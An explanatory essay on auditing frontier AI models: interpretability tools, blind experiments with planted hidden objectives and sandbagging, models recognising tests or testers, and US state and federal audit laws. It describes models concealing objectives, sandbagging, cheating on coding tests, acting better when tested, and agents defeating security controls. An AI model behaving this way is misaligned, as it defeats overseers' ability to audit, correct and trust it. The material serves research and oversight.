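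The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes closest to the logic of the 1970 law. In a statement to the US Senate, he said developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. He anticipated the objection that some harmful behaviour is too hard for developers of language models to prevent, and replied, "This is no excuse." If developers could not sell a system without such evidence, they would have a strong reason to pay for better ways of producing it, but also a reason to promote the most lenient method a regulator might accept.

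Others doubt that AI is ready for this approach. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and recommends incentives to improve safety practices and benchmarks before any mandate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also compares AI with seat belts. It warns that society spent decades debating seat belts, which demonstrably work, but has only a fraction of that time for AI. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* raises a more basic objection, that regulation based on managing risk typically assumes a technology can and should be fixed so that people can use it. For some uses of AI, a ban may be more appropriate than a deadline for making them safe.

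The seat belt comparison mostly concerns remedies. For audits, the harder problem is that some laws already require evidence of properties for which there is no agreed test. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives in a model, and that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that governance efforts rarely specify how understanding a model's internal workings would help implement them. A legal deadline would therefore give researchers a much less definite target than the limit of 0.41 grams per mile gave carmakers.

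The European platform audits show that demand for evidence does not reliably produce a method. Auditors had a legal duty and extensive access, but some disclaimed any assurance about the algorithms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that weak rules can even reduce safety if they apply only to companies that adapt a general-purpose AI system for particular uses. Stronger rules for both these companies and the system's creator can improve safety and performance. But the model assumes that safety is a known quantity, so it does not show how a regulator could enforce those rules without a way to measure safety.

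A legal duty could probably spur the development of some missing AI measurements, especially where the law defines the property to be measured and researchers can check a new method on cases with known answers. A regulator could require the measurements that already work, as Ruckelshaus required converters in California, and set a later deadline for the rest. It would also need its own experts to test new methods, because the companies that must pass a test have an interest in how strict it is.

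## Audits of language models with interpretability tools

To test audit tools for language models, researchers have to create cases where the fault is already known. They train a fault into a model, keep it secret, and see whether other people or programs can find it. Since 2025 they have done this with hundreds of models. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped in some of these experiments, usually by a few percentage points, and made no difference in others.

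### What outputs may not reveal

An auditor can count a chatbot's wrong or offensive answers without looking inside the model, but outputs are weaker evidence of a model's goals, its capabilities, and its behavior outside of tests.

A model has a hidden objective if it consistently pursues a goal that its developer did not intend and its answers do not reveal. Suppose an assistant gives sound financial advice, except that it always favours one bank. An auditor who never asks about that bank will notice nothing wrong.

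A model may also perform below its true ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly in a test of dangerous biological knowledge may know no more than that, or it may know nearly everything and give wrong answers anyway. The transcripts can be identical in both cases. Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a misleadingly low score could lead them to release it with too few.

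A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with real users, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in dozens of successive layers. The model uses these numbers, called activations, to predict the next word. They are hard to interpret because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things.

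A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Its training minimises this quantity:

total = reconstruction error + λ × combined strength of the active patterns

A larger λ leaves fewer patterns active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose the activations for the word "subsidy" are reconstructed as 3 × pattern 812 plus 1.5 × pattern 4,071. A researcher or another language model reads the texts in which pattern 812 is most active, sees that they all concern government spending, and labels the pattern "government spending". An auditor can then list the labelled patterns, or features, that are active while the model answers. But the labels can mislead. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a feature may seem to represent a concept but stay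 inactive in some cases where the concept is present.

A probe is a simple classifier for activations. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest answers and fits a weight *w* to each activation *x*:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probe classifies an answer as dishonest if its score is above zero. It takes little enough computation to run on every answer, but it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied dishonesty in its training examples, such as a hesitant tone.

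To steer a model, the auditor subtracts its average activations for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to its activations as it writes. The auditor hopes that steering will produce admissions that would not otherwise appear in the model's answers.

Several methods put activations into words. The logit lens applies a model's final step, which converts activations into predictions of the next word, to an earlier layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, while a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of them. An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model that makes the model report what it learned to do in training. Fluent descriptions can still be false. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* reports that inserting text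 into a model's answers made an introspection adapter misreport almost every time, even when the text was neutral.

Finding information in a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it, but researchers can test this with activation patching. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.2 on a slightly altered one. The researcher runs the altered prompt again, but replaces one component's activations with those from the original prompt. If the probability rises to 0.7, the replacement has restored 0.5 of the 0.7 lost, so that component probably contributes to the answer. Lan and colleagues caution that the choice of altered prompt or measure can change which components look important.

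### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a blind experiment on which many later ones build. Developers commonly train a chatbot to produce answers that a second program, the reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, even where those scores were mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal the objective when questioned. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits.

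Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect its weights and search its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and unusual prompts. One such prompt makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can work because a model may have learned to withhold information only when it answers as the assistant.

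The result seems to favour deeper access, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helps. The training documents described the flaws in plain language, so an auditor who could search them might hardly need to look inside the model. An auditor of a commercial model may not receive such documents. The sample was also small, with four teams and one model, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

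### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and used one of two forms of training against admitting it. Covering every combination took 56 models.

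The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | White-box? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continue a plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
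| Write the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continue an answer that the auditor began, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Read results from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steer towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers. Without it, the same three prompting methods scored about 35%, no better than chat, so the gain came from using the methods systematically.

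White-box tools helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker training against admitting it. Averaged over five white-box tools, the agent's success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but the best prompting method reached 86.6%. The white-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

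A tool can make an auditor less effective by suggesting false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditing agent investigated them. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence from the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

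The agent identified a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with prompting that used a helper model. No white-box tool helped it find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but the method that writes the user's messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. That method produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent could see what to test.

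### A game with concealed capabilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with its partners. One team prepared five models. Two performed well below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was there. The other three were harmless but could have habits that looked suspicious.

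A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which of five models were sandbagging. It classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The team relied too heavily on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but harmless habits such as using double negatives also triggered them.

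The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove concealment. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

By fine-tuning a model before measuring its performance, a developer may be able to learn what the model can do without determining whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but they warn that a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might resist such training more than their password-controlled models did. The game is also too small to give a reliable detection rate.

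### When internal evidence adds information

An internal tool can help only if it tells the auditor something that the model's answers do not. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make this exact in *Pando*. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V any explanation the model gave, X a new question, Y the model's answer to it, and W the output of an internal tool. With W, the best possible accuracy in predicting Y rises by at most:

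√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the amount by which W reduces the remaining uncertainty about Y. A completely unpredictable yes-or-no answer has an uncertainty of about 0.69 on this scale. A tool that reduces uncertainty by 0.005 can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and in full, there may be no uncertainty left for the tool to reduce.

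Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models had learned to explain their true rule, a third explained a false one, and a third had learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and predicted others.

When the explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were absent or false, tools that calculate how strongly each input affects the decision, as Shapley explanations try to do, added 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Their results mostly reflected which facts appeared in the prompt, whether or not the model's decision depended on them.

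All of these faults were artificial. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent picked out strange answers and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

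A second agent had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders than when it only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues found this even with models from three companies that were much stronger than the small one AuditBench used for its agent, so a weak investigator may not explain AuditBench's failures. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited detail and the odd behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

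Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to understate their value. But his test allowed only tools that read activations, which excludes steering. Explaining a visible oddity is also a different task from finding a hidden objective, and an auditor with access to the model could just run the edited prompt.

The value of white-box tools, which use a model's internals, varied with the type of bias in medical advice. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, and a judge scored its descriptions of the bias from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools helped the auditor describe the racial bias, but steering lowered its score for the age bias by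 0.21.

An auditor who already suspects a racial bias can test for it without these internal tools by changing only the patient's race in a set of cases and comparing the recommended doses. The tools could help her mainly by suggesting which characteristic to change.

### Why planted faults are an uncertain guide

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model briefly on a narrow set of examples. This can leave obvious traces in the model's activations, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed gradually in ordinary training.

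In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers instead mixed the quirk into one stage of the model's normal training, which is more realistic, and 16.3% when they trained a model on the outputs of another model that already had the quirk.

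The best results also generally required comparing the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. A developer may have such a version, but an outside auditor will not unless the developer provides it. If a fault arose early in training, there may be no similarly capable version without it.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that the training used to make the *Pando* models had damaged their general abilities. One model gave no explanation when asked to explain its decision. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools failed partly because the test models were damaged.

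Researchers also train many test models to resist questioning, whereas a natural fault may appear openly in ordinary answers. The success rate on planted faults is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate on natural ones, and could be too high or too low.

### Models that recognise a test or a tester

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to check whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising artificial situations, and that in some cases the model then behaved worse. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. Suppressing representations in this way, called steering, can disrupt a model in other ways, so auditors also need to compare the results with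 those of equally large changes in random directions.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have learned to recognise tests mostly from the training meant to align it. An earlier experimental model had seemed to learn this from training for capability. If he is right, a developer could make its model harder to audit while trying to make it safer.

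Models may be able to detect some test methods. One of AuditBench's best tools writes the start of a model's answer and lets the model continue. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that such tests could become invalid if a model can tell that it did not write the inserted text.

A model may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 the research laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude models with 280 user identities through details such as an email address and a job description. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known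 people in AI than for the general public, and 5.0 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to respond to her borderline requests with suspicion.

The effect also appeared in other models. Of 24 models from several developers, 22 stated lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned recognising the user in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The written reasoning of newer models generally reveals less about such influences, so auditors can rely on it less.

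The average shifts are small, and the researchers found no clearly harmful behaviour. But a well-known auditor who logs in under her own name may be testing a slightly different system from the one the public uses. She could check for this by repeating the tests under ordinary names.

### Whether auditors need to look inside

The experiments partly support Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The team that could only send prompts failed to find the hidden objective, and fine-tuning, a form of white-box access, was the most useful method in the sandbagging game. But fine-tuning does not require understanding activations. An auditor with the weights can also compare versions of the model or run as many tests as her resources allow. The case for deeper access is therefore stronger than the case for interpretability. Even AuditBench's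 best black-box tools need precise control over the text the model receives, which a public chat service may not allow.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability tools and has an interest in their success, although its researchers co-wrote AuditBench and the study that found no benefit on natural behaviour.

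Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he expected that neither interpretability nor black-box methods would become highly reliable in time. One reason is that a tool that captures only part of a model's computation cannot prove that the rest is harmless. He still wanted interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. The results from 2026 fit his forecast better than Amodei's goal, although the date for that goal has not arrived.

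Even a weak additional method can be useful. If prompting misses 40% of faults and an interpretability tool misses 80%, and their failures are independent, the two together miss only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. In practice, faults that are hard to find by prompting may also be hard to find with the tool. False leads can also waste the auditor's time, as they often did for AuditBench's agent.

### What regulators would need from the tools

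*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements for using internal evidence in regulation. Experts in a field such as medicine must define the safety property. Technical auditors must then locate and validate the circuits behind it, which are groups of internal components that jointly produce a behaviour. They must also translate the result into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour it covers. If the developer corrects a fault, someone must check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

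Current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits in large models, and they cannot translate circuits faithfully while measuring coverage, which is the share of a model's decisions that a circuit accounts for. If a circuit accounts for 60% of a medical model's dosage decisions, an auditor learns nothing from it about the other 40%.

Interpretability researchers can also disagree about what they have found. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines that researchers can openly criticise and revise. Such guidelines might require an auditor to test a claim on examples she did not pick herself, and to change the relevant activations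 to confirm that they cause the behaviour. They might also require her to run the method on a randomly scrambled network, because a method that detects "deception" there too is at fault.

Lan and colleagues do not want such guidelines to become a checklist for certifying quality. A law could still refer to the guidelines, as the EU AI Act refers to harmonised standards, but researchers would first have to agree on them.

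*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a paper from the company Lexsi Labs, argues that developers should design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and permanent records of internal activity. It concedes that this may make models somewhat less capable, and that current methods require a lot of expert labour and do not scale to the most advanced models. It also warns of "explanation theater", meaning accounts of a model that seem convincing but fail under scrutiny.

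### What an auditor could attest today

An auditor can attest to a fault she has found. If changing only the patient's race changes the dose a model recommends in 30 of 200 matched cases, other people with access to the model can repeat the test without first explaining how the model works internally. She can also attest to a minimum level of capability. If a model answers 80% of the questions in a test after training on one example, a user who can fine-tune it could get at least that level of performance, whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

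An auditor can also estimate an upper limit on how common a fault is. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no harmful answers, the true rate in such use is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and it does not cover unusual prompts that someone might write deliberately.

No current method would justify a signed statement that a model has no hidden objective, is not concealing a capability, or will behave equally well when nobody is testing it. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent, and the later experiments have not settled it. An auditor could, however, publish how often she finds faults planted to test her. If she found 12 of 20 faults that someone else had hidden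 in copies of the model, readers would know that she missed 40% and could judge a report of no faults in the real model accordingly.

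## Audit laws for frontier AI developers

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has begun to regulate the auditors themselves, and a bill in Congress would have an auditor judge whether a developer keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Auditors cannot yet rule out a hidden objective in a language model, so how feasible an audit is depends on what the law requires them to determine. Illinois mostly avoids this problem by requiring an audit of the company's conduct rather than its models.

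### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines large frontier developers as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

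The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

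Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it reviews safeguards before a release, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The Act does not set thresholds for any of these, so a company can make its audit easier by promising less, much as Meta chose its own definition of "timely" for its European auditors.

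The auditor must determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with these duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but no state body approves auditors.

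Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, whereas the EU's rules for platform audits cover staff and systems. An auditor could argue that model weights are "materials", but a developer could reply that checking compliance with a written framework does not require them. Guidehouse faced a similar limit when it reviewed Meta's advertising system.

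Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. If the two offices request access to the report, the Act still entitles them to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the two offices from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not specify how.

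A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A bad finding can therefore have legal consequences, unlike under New York City's hiring law. The fines are small, though. The Act covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue.

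Illinois also avoids one of New York's problems with scope. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can then compare that list with the published audits to see which registered companies have no report.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI. Under the first, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers do not have to hire one.

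The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not take on a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Mondaq adds that they may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how it should correct any deficiencies. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, whereas the Illinois Act has no penalties for careless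 auditors.

California gives developers one reason to commission an audit voluntarily. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also count against the company, for example if the auditor found the fault and the company ignored it.

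Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons, and cases in which AI agents worked alone or together to defeat companies' security protocols. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, eight months earlier than the law required. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the main work on the registry, about a year earlier than before.

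The order imposes no new duties on developers. State officials and outside experts had until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four possible changes:

- Require frontier developers to host a verification organisation in their laboratories, where it would conduct regular audits.
- Have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified against standards that such an organisation considers adequate.
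- Develop an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, and have an outside organisation check continuously that it works.
- Widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

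The Illinois definitions show why the fourth change could matter. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside these categories, so the developer might not have to report the break-in.

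Illinois requires developers to be audited but has no system for approving auditors. California will have such a system, but it does not require audits. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires this. Virginia may follow California. Its legislators ordered a study of licences for AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

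### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has a more ambitious audit requirement than the one in Illinois. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to meet the bill's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk". OpenAI supports independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

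If the bill became law, it could replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets developers comply with a federal law instead if the state has designated that law and its audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls and detection mechanisms work as intended, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

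The Accord has no legal force. It does not set qualifications for auditors, specify what they should test or require anyone to publish the results. A signatory could therefore hire an auditor, receive a poor report and keep it private without breaking the Accord. The Accord does say that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

### Three questions and the evidence they need

These laws and proposals raise three different questions.

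| Question | Evidence needed | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Dated records, approvals and interviews | Illinois; audits under California's rules |
| Do its controls work? | Tests of the controls, including attempts to get round them | White House Accord; Illinois in part |
| Is the model acceptably safe? | A limit on risk, and evidence of what the model could do in use | FRONTIER Act |

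Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift in AI laws from requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk to requiring outsiders to verify it. An auditor can verify that a company followed its framework without knowing much about the model. For example, if the company promised to test a model before release, the auditor can look for records of the tests, which will usually be missing if the company didn't run them.

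The auditor has to use a control to find out whether it works. The Accord's phrase "operating as intended" could mean only that a filter for dangerous requests runs on every conversation, or it could mean that the filter stops people trying to get past it, which takes much more work to establish.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would formally examine the company's protocols, not the model. But nobody can judge whether a protocol is rigorous enough without some idea of how dangerous the model is, since weak precautions may be adequate for a model that knows little about weapons.

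The Illinois Act touches on the same problem in one place, its ban on materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk. The ban is in the section whose requirements the auditor has to check, so if a developer writes that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor can hardly ignore whether that is true. However, the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor can therefore ask what tests the developer had run when it made the statement, without having to prove what the model can do.

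### How an auditor could check a release decision

Illinois requires a developer to describe in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model. Suppose a company makes three promises in its framework. Staff will test how well each new model answers questions about making biological weapons. If a model scores above 60%, the company will add a filter that blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests. The chief safety officer will then approve the release in writing. An auditor has to find out whether the company kept these promises in 2028.

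The auditor first needs the version of the framework that applied on the day of each release. The company may change its framework during the year, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. She also needs a complete list of releases. The safety team's own list might omit a model that was released without going through the safety process, so she compares it with public announcements and with billing records that show which models customers used. She then matches each release date to the framework version in force that day.

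| Release | Tests finished | Written approval | Public release | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 March | 10 March | 14 March | Followed the framework |
| Model A, updated | 2 June | 12 June | 8 June | Approval four days late |
| Model B | No record | 1 September | 4 September | No evidence of tests |

Interviews help explain the gaps. The safety officer may say that she approved the update by telephone on 7 June and signed the form later, and the auditor can look for messages from that day to support this. The company may claim that Model B was a minor update that needed no tests. The auditor would then have to check the framework again, because the Act lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides whether it has substantially modified a model. The auditor can do all this without access to any model.

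Testing the filter does require access. The auditor writes 500 dangerous requests that the developer has not seen, and the filter blocks 460 of them, or 92%, which is below the developer's figure of 95%. A filter that really blocked 95% would do this badly less than 1% of the time, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance. But the auditor's requests may have been harder to block than the developer's, so she needs to know how the developer calculated its figure before she reports a broken promise.

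It is unclear whether an Illinois auditor has to go this far. The Act requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, but it specifies only that the assessment cover the appointment and authority of senior staff, and it does not require the auditor to test a safeguard. The Act also refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer.

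The auditor's report would describe the late approval, the missing tests and perhaps the weak filter, explain which deviations she considers material, and recommend changes. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million. Even if the auditor had found no deviations, her report would not establish whether 60% was a sensible threshold, whether the model had hidden some of its knowledge in the tests, or whether a filter that blocks 95% of attempts is good enough. If 1,000 people each made one serious attempt in a year, that filter would let through 50.

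### Why acceptable safety is harder to establish

An auditor who finds a reliable way to get weapon instructions from a model has good evidence that the model is not acceptably safe. Establishing that a model is safe enough takes far more evidence.

Suppose Congress decided that a frontier model may cause at most one catastrophe per 10,000 years of operation. To support this with 95% confidence from a clean record alone, an auditor would need about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. With 100 comparable models in use at once, that would take 300 years. She would have to estimate the risk instead, perhaps like this:

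catastrophes per year = serious attempts × share that pass the filter × chance that the model's help leads to a catastrophe

If 100 people make a serious attempt each year and 5% get past the filter, the model helps five of them. If the chance that this help leads to a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected rate is 0.005 a year, or one catastrophe in 200 years, and the model fails. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected rate is one in 20,000 years, and the model passes. The same filter can therefore pass or fail depending on that chance, which the auditor has no good way to measure. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the model causes harm on its own. To assess that, the auditor would need evidence about hidden objectives and about how the model behaves outside tests.

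Better capability tests and interpretability tools could narrow some of these estimates, but how much risk is acceptable is a political decision. If Congress left that decision to auditors, each could choose a different limit.

### Levels of assurance

Some proposals would grade audits by how much the auditor could see and test. In January 2026, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

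Grades would help readers of the invented report. An auditor who saw only documents could attest that approvals came before releases. With access to the filter, she could add that it blocked 92% of her requests. With continuous access, she could inspect records at times the company had not prepared for. Illinois already requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but audits of different companies may be difficult to compare without a common scale.

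Such a scale may reflect an auditor's access and effort more than her results. A high level would mean more if she also had to publish how often she finds planted faults.

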